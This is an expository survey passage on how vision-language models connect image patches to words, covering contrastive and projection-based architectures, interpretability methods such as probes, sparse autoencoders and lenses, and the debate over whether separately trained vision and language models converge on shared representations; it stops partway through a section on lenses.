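# Cross-modal grounding in vision-language models, and whether it makes their concepts readable

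## What grounding means and how a model joins images to words

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that works with images and text together. Some VLMs match pictures with descriptions; others answer questions about a photograph, read a scanned document or operate a computer from screenshots. Images and text are two modalities, or kinds of input, and the model represents both as lists of numbers. Researchers want to know how those numbers come to connect particular parts of an image with particular words, and whether a person could read these connections to check what the model picked up from the image.

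Suppose a user gives a VLM a photograph of a stone tower with a clock and asks, "What is on the tower?" Software first cuts the photograph into a grid of small squares, called patches, each containing only red, green and blue brightness values. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, converts each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The encoder also passes information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the clock face reflects some of the tower around it. A smaller network then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words.

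The language model receives a single sequence of vectors, with one for each piece of the image (a visual token) followed by one for each word or word-part of the question. It processes the sequence in layers, each of which updates every vector. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so information about the clock-face patches can reach the end of the question. There, the last layer produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and "clock" should rank near the top.

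The right answer is weak evidence that any of this happened. Towers in photographs often have clocks on them, so a language model could produce "clock" from the question alone. Finding out whether the word came from the clock-face patches requires examining the model's internal activity.

### Two senses of grounding

"Grounding" usually means the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. He proposed building symbols on two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are analogues of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and they are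 enough for judging whether two horses look alike. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things that might be mistaken for them, and the name "horse" attaches to these representations. Harnad considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning such features.

A vision encoder that feeds a language model closely resembles this proposal, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this does not by itself show that VLMs have solved the problem. They separate five notions of grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and hold that the problem concerns referential grounding, which is whether an internal state is about something in the world. On their account, a model trained only on text may have referential grounding, and training on images as well does not guarantee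 it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) connects the problem to geometry through Søgaard's suggestion that the arrangement of word vectors may already mirror the arrangement of things in the world.

Research on VLMs mostly uses "grounding" more narrowly, to mean the connection between a word or concept and the part of the image it refers to. In the example, this is the connection between "clock" and the patches that cover the clock face. A model could have this connection whichever theory of meaning is right, and experiments can test for it. The form of the connection depends on how the model was built, and most VLMs use one of three designs.

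### Two encoders trained on matching pairs

The simplest design has one encoder for images and one for text, and it generates no text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this design popular. Each encoder condenses its whole input into a single vector, and training adjusts both encoders until an image and its caption get similar vectors. The result is a joint embedding, a single space that holds the vectors for both images and captions.

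Similarity here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, and it ignores their lengths. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs, and write s_ij for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The model's probability of choosing the right caption for image i is

P(caption i | image i) = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

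where τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. The probability of choosing the right image for caption i has the same form, with the sum running over images. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, averages the two:

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i ( log P(caption i | image i) + log P(image i | caption i) )

An invented batch of three pairs shows what this does. Suppose the cosine similarities are as follows, with the matching pairs on the diagonal.

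| | "a stone tower with gold clocks" | "a dog on a sofa" | "a cat on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the tower | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of the dog | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Photograph of the cat | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With τ = 0.1, the tower's row becomes 5, 1 and 2, and the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption gets a probability of 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94, which adds 0.07 to the sum. The dog photograph's own caption gets a probability of only 0.71, which adds 0.35, and the cat photograph adds 0.02. The three terms for the columns, which match captions to images, are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.07. The average of all six terms is about 0.12, compared with 1.10 for a model that guesses at random. Half of the total comes from the dog photograph, whose vector is almost as close to the cat caption as to its own, so the next training step will mostly push the dog photograph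 and the cat caption apart.

The tower pair needs hardly any correction because nothing else in the batch resembles a tower, so the encoders can match the pair without registering the clocks. The loss would train the encoders to use the word "clocks" only if the batch also held a tower without them. Even then, the loss compares whole images with whole captions and contains no term for where the clocks are. It also depends only on how much more similar matching pairs are than mismatched ones, so a model can satisfy it while all its image vectors lie apart from all its text vectors, a separation known as the modality gap.

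Many newer encoders use a variant, the sigmoid loss, that treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the image and caption belong together. The penalty for a cell is −log σ(z(a·s_ij + b)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and a and b are learned numbers. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes an encoder trained this way on 8 billion Chinese and English image-text pairs, in batches of about 64,000.

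### A vision encoder joined to a language model

A joint embedding can rank captions but cannot write an answer. For that, developers connect a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called a projection. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give the steps in a compact form. The encoder turns the image into vectors v_1 to v_T, one per patch. The projection converts each of them to the size of the language model's word vectors:

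p_i = proj(v_i)

In the simplest case proj is a single matrix; more often it is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a short stack of matrices with a nonlinear step in between. The text goes through the language model's own lookup table and becomes vectors e_1 to e_M. The language model then receives the two lists joined end to end:

x = (p_1, …, p_T, e_1, …, e_M)

Training uses images with captions. The text consists of an instruction followed by the caption, and the loss counts only the caption's tokens y_t:

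L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, image)

Here y_<t is all the text before position t. If the model gives "clocks" a probability of 0.2 after "a stone tower with gold", the loss for that word is 1.61; at a probability of 0.8, it is 0.22. Training traces this loss back through the language model to the projection, then adjusts the projection so that the same patches make "clocks" more probable.

The loss does not specify what p_i should look like. The vector for a clock-face patch only has to have the right effect on the words that follow, and it need not resemble the language model's vector for the word "clock". If it does resemble a word's vector, that is an empirical finding about the trained model, because the objective does not guarantee it.

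In their main experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projection, a three-layer MLP, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They combined three language models with three vision encoders and had another model grade the resulting captions from 1 to 10. The average was 6.0, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a finished product with much more training. So a language model trained only on text can make reasonable use of image vectors when only the projection is trained. The scores depended heavily on the encoder, averaging 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP, which had learned from captions, and 4.4 with DINOv2, which had learned from images alone.

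*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result for a larger model. It compares a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, a newer image-only encoder of the same size, and finds that training with DINOv3 converges slowly. The report calls language alignment in the encoder "a prerequisite for efficient VL modeling", and the word "efficient" is important. An average of 4.4 is poor but well above the bottom of the scale, so an encoder trained without text still produces vectors from which a small network can recover much of what a caption needs.

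Production models begin in the same way and then train everything. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder, a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, and a Qwen3 language model. Training changes only the MLP for the first 67 billion tokens, then all three parts for roughly 2.1 trillion more. The predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, had the same three parts. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its patch vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Once training changes the language model's weights, its word vectors are no longer those of a text-only model, so findings from frozen language models may not apply.

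Qwen3-VL also delivers visual information at more than one depth. It takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that implementations differ. In the original version, the added vectors come from closer crops of the image, and a square photograph has four times as many of them as there are tokens for the overall view. In Qwen's version, they cover the same grid as the input but come from different depths in the encoder. The STEP3-VL team tried the technique and left it out because they judged the benefit too small for the computation. In models that use it, the input vector p_i is an incomplete record of what the language model receives about a patch.

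### Training on both modalities from the start

A third design has no separately trained parts. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on documents in which images and text alternate. The image patches are converted to vectors and placed among the text tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. The loss has the same form as the caption loss, but it sums over all text tokens in the document and has no terms for image positions. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes a model of this kind trained on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. It uses a single layer to map patches to vectors, with no pre-trained vision encoder.

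In the clock tower example, a single matrix multiplication turns the clock-face patch into a vector that contains little more than the patch's colours, so the layers that process language must also recognise the clock. No earlier contrastive training has tied the image vectors to captions. The word vectors also don't come from an older text-only model, which could have provided a fixed reference for reading the visual ones, because both kinds of vector are learned together.

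A model trained on images and words together from the first step can evidently still process them in separate places. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also trains models from scratch, but with a loss for images as well. The models predict text token by token and learn to generate images by diffusion, that is, by removing noise step by step. Some of the models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. In these models the subnetworks specialised by modality, though no one had designed them to.

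### Which designs current models use

Developers now call many models "native", but they use the label for more than one design. In *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind describes the whole family as natively multimodal, but four of the five models have a separate vision encoder with frozen weights. The encoder has 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and 550 million in the two largest. The 12-billion-parameter model, which the team trained from scratch, has no encoder. It multiplies each patch of 48 × 48 pixels by one matrix and adds the patch's coordinates. On MMMU Pro, a test of academic questions that involve images, it scores 69.1, between the next smaller model at 52.6 and the next larger at 73.8. That is about what we would expect for its size, so omitting the encoder does not seem to have lowered its score much.

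Elsewhere, "native" refers to when images enter training. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement introduces "a native vision-language model", and the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, credits early fusion, which means training on mixed image and text tokens from an early stage. The model still has a vision encoder, according to a technical summary by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, likewise favors early fusion with a lower proportion of visual tokens over the older practice of adding many of them late. But according to NVIDIA's documentation, training continued from Kimi-K2-Base, an existing language model, on about 15 trillion mixed tokens, and the reference page *Kimi K2.5* lists a separate encoder of around 425 million parameters. The GLM-5V-Turbo report, which has "native" in its title, also describes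 a new vision encoder in its first technical section.

Most open models still join an image encoder to a language model, and the encoder has usually been through contrastive training first. A minority have no encoder and still perform well. It is unclear how far this pattern holds for the leading commercial systems, because their developers generally do not publish their architectures.

### Tools for looking inside

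In all three designs, researchers can record the vectors that each layer computes. A model with 30 layers computes 30 successive vectors for the clock-face patch. Vectors from early layers tend to resemble the input, and those from late layers the coming output, so a finding about one layer may not hold for another.

A vector is a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number. Its direction is the way it points from the origin, regardless of its length. Much research on the inside of neural networks assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature. Under this assumption, the further a vector extends along the "clock" direction, the more strongly the concept of a clock is present.

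A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether a patch shows part of a clock. If the probe succeeds on new images, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds features without anyone naming them in advance. It approximates a vector h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ b + Σ_k a_k f_k, where b is a constant vector, the f_k are the features, and most of the strengths a_k are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it, for example "clock faces".

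An intervention is a change to the model's internal vectors to test whether the output changes as predicted. A researcher might remove the supposed clock feature from the clock-face patches, or replace their vectors with vectors from a photograph of a tower with a bell. If the answer changes from "clock" to "bell", the replaced vectors contributed to the original answer.

### What "shared representation" can mean

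Studies that apply these tools often conclude that images and text do or do not share representations, but "share representations" can mean at least four different things.

The weakest kind of match between images and text concerns neighbourhoods. In a set of a thousand captioned photographs, the nearest neighbours of a clock tower photograph might be photographs of a church and a town hall. Its caption also has nearest neighbours among the other captions. If photographs and their captions largely have the same items as neighbours, the two sets of vectors are similarly arranged. A common measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, which is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two sets have in common. With k = 5 and two common neighbours, the clock tower contributes 0.4 to that average. The measure never compares an image vector directly with a text vector, so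 the vectors can come from separate models with different numbers of dimensions, and the two sets can agree even if one is rotated relative to the other.

A stronger claim is that the vectors themselves are close or parallel. Similar neighbourhoods imply neither, and both comparisons make sense only within one space. Close means that the vector for the clock face has a high cosine similarity with the vector for "clock". Parallel means that the step from a plain tower to a tower with a clock runs in the same direction for photographs as for captions, even if all the photographs lie some distance from all the captions.

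Another claim is that a single feature in an SAE's dictionary is active for both clock-face patches and the word "clock". This can be true even when the cosine similarity between the patch and word vectors is modest, because each vector also contains much other information, such as position in the image or grammatical role. Two vectors can also have a high cosine similarity because of a component that nearly all vectors in that layer share, in which case the similarity is weak evidence that both represent clocks.

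The strongest claim is that the feature plays the same causal role for images and text. If so, removing it should make "clock" less likely both when the input is the photograph and when it is a sentence about a tower whose hands show half past three. But a feature can be active for both inputs without affecting either answer, or it can affect only the answer for text. Only intervening on the feature in both modalities can distinguish these cases. This takes more work than measuring similarity, which is probably one reason more studies support the weaker claims.

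In practice, some of the four claims can be true of a model while others are false, so a study that finds similar neighbourhoods and a study that finds separate features for images and for words can both be right about the same model.

### What "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" is similarly ambiguous. Krojer and colleagues use a lens, a method that describes an internal vector by the words or sentences whose vectors are most similar to it. In one of their examples, a visual token from a photograph of a tower matches the word "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". They count a visual token as interpretable if the language model GPT-5, acting as judge, finds that at least one of the top five descriptions fits. A description may fit because it names something visible at the token's location, is conceptually related, or names something elsewhere in the image.

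By this standard, a vector is "interpretable" if an observer can put a sensible label on it. This is reasonable for studying how image vectors relate to word vectors, but it is generous. A token from a patch of empty sky would pass with the label "clocks", since there is a clock elsewhere in the picture. That label is informative about what the model has encoded overall, but it is close to the wrong answer to a question about grounding.

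In another sense of the word, the label must predict what the model does. If a vector stands for the clock, removing it should make the answer "clock" less likely without changing an answer about the colour of the stone. A sensible label can fail this test because the model took its answer from other patches, or from the general association between towers and clocks. The label may also be close but wrong, if the vector responds to round, pale objects and would respond in the same way to a plate. A vector that nobody can name may still strongly affect the answer.

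In a fair test, researchers state their prediction before the intervention and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, because almost any large enough change will alter the model's answer. A label that has passed only the judge is still a hypothesis about the model, so people who oversee a model by checking what it perceives and why it acts need labels that pass this test.

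## Comparisons of vision and language models trained apart

A vision encoder trained only on images and a language model trained only on text share no training data. If both still represent clock towers as similar to churches and unlike dogs, part of the connection between pictures and words exists before anyone joins the two models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that separately trained models do agree in this way, and agree more as they improve, because neural networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

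If the hypothesis were true, grounding would be easy. Two models whose representations had the same structure would differ only by a simple conversion, and a modest number of captioned photographs should be enough to find it. Huh and colleagues infer that a language model could have some grounding in the visual world without any training on images, and that captioned images might mainly let models learn from fewer examples. They do not claim that such a model could process raw pixels. The success of small projections between frozen models fits the hypothesis, but training a projection on many captions could also create a correspondence that was not there before training.

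### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case. Suppose that the world consists of discrete events, and that each event has exactly one picture and one description, either of which identifies it. An encoder for one modality learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b (a similarity that also depends on the vectors' lengths) comes to equal their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

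PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If clock towers and town squares occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or 1.39. Because pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, the PMI is the same for both, so an image encoder and a text encoder learn the same similarities even when trained separately.

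Ordinary captions violate the assumption, since "a stone tower with gold clocks" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information shared by the two modalities to limit agreement. In an initial test, longer captions increased agreement.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that the one-to-one assumption already makes the table of PMI values identical in every modality. It adds that representations cannot converge on a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, the only one experiments can test, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their data and need not recover reality itself.

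### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, part of a dataset called WIT. A vision model gave one vector for each image, and a language model gave one for each caption, averaged over the caption's tokens. For item i, let S_img(i) be the k images nearest to its image and S_text(i) the k captions nearest to its caption. In symbols, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score for n items is

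score = (1/n) Σ_i |S_img(i) ∩ S_text(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the items that both sets contain. With the same images and k = 10, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, obtained 0.135 for DINOv2, the image-only encoder, and OpenLLaMA, an open language model. A score of 0.135 means that an item's ten nearest images and ten nearest captions have 1.35 items in common on average. If the two models were unrelated, each of the ten image neighbours would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being a caption neighbour, so the expected overlap would be about 0.1 items. The models therefore agree about 14 times as often as chance would predict, and still disagree on more than eight neighbours in ten.

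Huh and colleagues found scores of about 0.16 at most. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. They based their case for convergence on the trend instead. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

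The choice of measure affected this result. The team first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that a model's exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. This is a sensible reason to compare neighbours instead, but it narrows the claim from a shared model of reality to agreement on which things are alike.

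### Correcting the scores for chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, width and depth. Width is the number of dimensions in a vector. For unrelated vectors, CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, a ratio that reached 8 in the original experiment. Width affects the neighbour score much less, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 scores, and the highest score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons.

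Their remedy is to measure chance directly. They shuffle the captions so that each belongs to a random image, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is the value that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If τ were 0.015, for example, a raw score of 0.135 would become 0.12 / 0.985, or 0.122. When the reported score is the highest over all layers, the score for each shuffle must be too, because correcting each layer pair separately still leaves the result somewhat inflated.

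Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A correlation of 0.45 still gives some support for a common global arrangement, but much less than the raw scores suggested. Even where models placed the same items near each other, the distances between those items did not match. The team therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

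Calibration rules out agreement that would also appear between mismatched images and captions, but it cannot determine what the remaining agreement is about. Suppose that photographs of churches on Wikipedia tend to be old and brown, and their captions tend to contain dates. Image vectors that reflect colour and text vectors that reflect dates would then share neighbours, and the shuffling test would correctly reject chance as the explanation, even if neither model represented churches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar point when it calls for a criterion that fixes what a representation is about, so that a spurious correlation does not count as a representation.

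### Larger collections of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have only a few other cars to match with, and its caption will be close to the captions of those same cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so the two models can reasonably pick different items.

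Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in a collection that large, but Koepke and colleagues argue that this is not a sign of convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

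The score did not fall when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which in a collection of 15 million is 150,000 items. Two models can agree on a set that large if they share little more than a division into broad kinds of scene or object. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured this coarse agreement. The local agreement that survived calibration is also coarse, because Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 as well.

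A stricter test would lower any score, so the researchers also compared models of the same modality. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. These pairs have an advantage because both models receive the same input, whereas a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. To find out how much the missing detail matters, the team used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object classes. Agreement improved with longer captions, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

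The researchers also ranked all pairs of items from these images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. By this measure, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as much as two vision models did. By CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions of variation, they agreed 83–92% as much. The correlation between the rankings was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same modality agreed on these additional directions, so the directions were not noise.

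One result fits less well with the idea that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Within a single ImageNet class, where broad categories can't raise the score, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher share than over the whole collection. So the models share some fine structure, at least when captions are detailed and the comparison uses all distances within a class. The neighbour score in a large collection is a stricter test, because a small difference in distance can replace all ten neighbours.

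The score also works poorly when images and captions do not correspond one to one. When the team added several captions for each image, or several images for each caption, the score fell, even though they counted any caption or image from the same source as a match. They attribute the drop to the measure, which cannot distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how densely images and captions cover the same scenes.

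### Newer language models and better captions

The original evidence that most suggested convergence was that more able language models aligned more closely with vision models. Two teams reach different conclusions about this trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. They took the straight line relating alignment to ability among the older models and checked whether it predicted the newer models' alignment. When ability was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line was a worse predictor than the newer models' average alignment, because alignment had levelled off. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the line was still partly predictive.

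In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue that caption quality affects how strongly alignment correlates with language-model ability. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, again using 1,024 items and ten neighbours, and correlated the alignment scores with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with long, careful human descriptions. It was 0.46 on WIT, whose captions are short and noisy, and a statistically insignificant 0.26 on CC3M, used here with short machine-written captions. Length alone does not explain the difference, since shortening the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length only reduced the correlation to 0.59. However, the images also differ between the datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caption quality.

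The two findings are compatible. A correlation across older and newer models can be high even if the newest ones have levelled off, and Herbst and colleagues did not test whether a line fitted to the older models predicts the newer ones. Their experiments also use only the nearest 1%, so they do not address the fall to 0.008.

The type of ability also matters. On DOCCI, alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. One plausible explanation is that a model's match with images improves with knowledge of what things are like, but not with skill at arithmetic. This is narrower than the original claim that greater ability of any kind leads towards a single representation.

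Herbst and colleagues also report scores for models of the same modality, for comparison. On WIT, the best match between any layer of DINOv3 and any layer of the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143. The best match between vision models was 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5 in many layers. With better captions, vision and language models exceeded 0.3, a large improvement but still well below the same-modality scores.

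### Agreement in a small part of each vector

Two models can represent some properties of an item similarly while the rest of their vectors has nothing in common. Herbst and colleagues tested this by compressing each model's vectors to the directions along which they vary most. About 100 dimensions retained most of the similarity between models, whereas the original text vectors had 1,536 to 5,120. Compressing much further destroyed the similarity. The rest of each vector may encode information specific to one modality, such as lighting in images or word choice in text.

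In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose an explanation for the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. They model a vector as a sum of a few attributes, such as "tower" and "stone", plus noise. An item's attributes are the same for every model, but each model assigns its own direction and weight to each attribute. Under this account, two items with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any good model, while the distances between less similar items depend on the weights. In support, Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and found that the resulting features often agreed across modalities better than the original vectors did.

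In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) fitted a linear map that predicts one model's vectors from the other's, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on items left out of the fitting. Such a map can pick out the relevant part of a vector, so it should find more agreement than a method that weighs every dimension equally. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably weaken the prediction of image vectors from text. Removing the background did, and removing the objects weakened it further. Scrambling the words of a caption greatly reduced how well image vectors predicted text vectors, though some of that drop may come from how a language model processes garbled text rather than from the loss of meaning.

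He and colleagues also compared alignment with human judgement, using 1,000 cases from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. The preferred images had higher alignment with the prompts than the rejected ones in every pair of models and in both directions of prediction. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions that matter to people. But they scored the preferred images as one group and the rejected images as another, so the result does not show how often the models would pick the winner in an individual case. People may also prefer images that are clearer and have fewer errors, and such images would be easier to predict from a caption for reasons unrelated to fine distinctions of meaning.

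Averaging gives further evidence of a common core. Alignment rose as the researchers averaged the vectors of more captions for the same image, up to about ten, or of more images for the same caption, up to about seven. Shuffled pairs showed no such gain. Averaging presumably removes what is particular to one caption's wording or one picture's composition and leaves what all of them describe.

### A theorem about training on two views of one scene

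If the wording of a caption obscures what it has in common with a photograph, training could discourage the encoder from representing the wording at all. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, turn this idea into a theorem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, called a positive pair, while a second term in the loss prevents it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem concerns several JEPAs, each trained on a different modality. Write z for a state of the world, g_m(z) for its appearance in modality m, and f_m for the encoder of that modality. Then

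f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

where h is one embedding common to all modalities and Q_m is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Encoders trained apart would thus learn the same representation, apart from the way it is turned. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and no two of them look the same in any modality.
- Positive pairs connect the same states with the same probabilities in every modality.
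- Training reaches the exact optimum for the full distribution of data.
- The optimum is unique except for rotation.
- The loss compares the two vectors directly, without the learned predictor that some JEPAs place between them.

The proof assumes that every state has its own distinct appearance, so switching from photographs to captions only relabels the states. Both encoders then have the same problem to solve, and if the solution is unique, it must be the same for both. The paper proves uniqueness for a simplified loss but assumes it for the loss used in the experiments. A second theorem covers positive pairs that differ between modalities, and bounds the resulting misalignment by how much they differ.

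The theorem does not prove that existing models converge. DINOv2 learns from crops of a single photograph, which share its viewpoint and lighting. A language model learns to continue a text, and the beginning and end of a document share an author's style. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "bad views" because they reward an encoder for representing things that the other modality lacks. "Good views", such as two captions of one photograph, share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun describe their argument about language models as a heuristic, since the formal result about bad views does not cover these models.

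To test this, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts for 940 million web images, using different texts for the same image as positive pairs. Its neighbour score with DINOv2 on WIT was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. The same encoder scored 0.111 when trained to predict the next token of the same texts. Both encoder scores are averages over three training runs. A fourth run with positive pairs, using a different setting, scored only 0.121, and including it would lower the 0.184 average to 0.168.

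The text encoder never received an image, but its training data contained much visual information. Images determined which texts were paired, and a captioning model that processes images with CLIP wrote most of the texts. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but weaker evidence about what a model can learn from language alone. A score of 0.184 also means that fewer than two in ten neighbours match.

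The same paper has more direct evidence for a common arrangement. It fitted a rotation from image vectors to text vectors on 30,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr dataset, then used it to caption images from another dataset, COCO. On CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, the rotation scored 0.802 and an unrestricted linear map scored 0.635. On Flickr, the unrestricted map did slightly better. We would expect the rotation to transfer better if the two spaces differ by a rotation, but a more restricted map also tends to overfit less. Even after rotation, an image and its caption had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3, compared with 1 in the theorem's ideal case.

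### From separate models to a joined one

All these comparisons use one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption. The vector for the tower photograph may have the same neighbours as the vector for its caption because both reflect old stone buildings. The score does not depend on whether the clock-face patches have any connection with the word "clocks".

Two models can have a high neighbour score and still be unable to match a picture with its description. On COCO and DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 had higher neighbour scores with text-only embedding models than CLIP's image encoder had with its own text encoder. Yet CLIP can choose the right caption for a photograph, while the separately trained models cannot do so until someone finds a map between their spaces. Similar relations among images and among captions can make that map easier to find.

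Once a projection joins the two models, the language model might use one "clock" feature for both the image patches and the written word, or a separate feature for each. The neighbour score between the original encoder and language model could be the same either way, so researchers have to examine the joined model's vectors to tell which it does.

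## Reading image tokens as words

Inside a joined model, visual tokens and words have vectors with the same number of dimensions, so a lens can describe a visual token by the words with the most similar vectors. If the token comes from a clock face and the closest word is "clock", the model has probably connected that part of the image with the right word. Early work with lenses suggested that visual tokens resemble words only in the later layers of the language model, but two studies from 2026 found a resemblance from the first layers on. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared visual tokens with different things.

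### One recipe and three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues point out that the common lenses all follow the same recipe. A researcher starts with a set of candidate descriptions, each of which has a reference vector r_j. Given the vector h of a visual token at some layer, the lens then works in three steps:

1. Compute a score s_j = f(h, r_j) for every candidate.
2. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores (k is often 5).
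3. Return their descriptions.

The method returns k descriptions for any vector, even a meaningless one, and the best match may not be close. In several models that Krojer and colleagues examined, the best matches in layer 16 clustered around cosine similarities of 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4.

Lenses differ in which reference vectors they compare visual tokens with and how they score the match. The oldest approach uses the language model's input embeddings, the vectors in its lookup table for words, and scores matches by cosine similarity. These embeddings are the obvious choice because visual tokens enter the language model alongside them.

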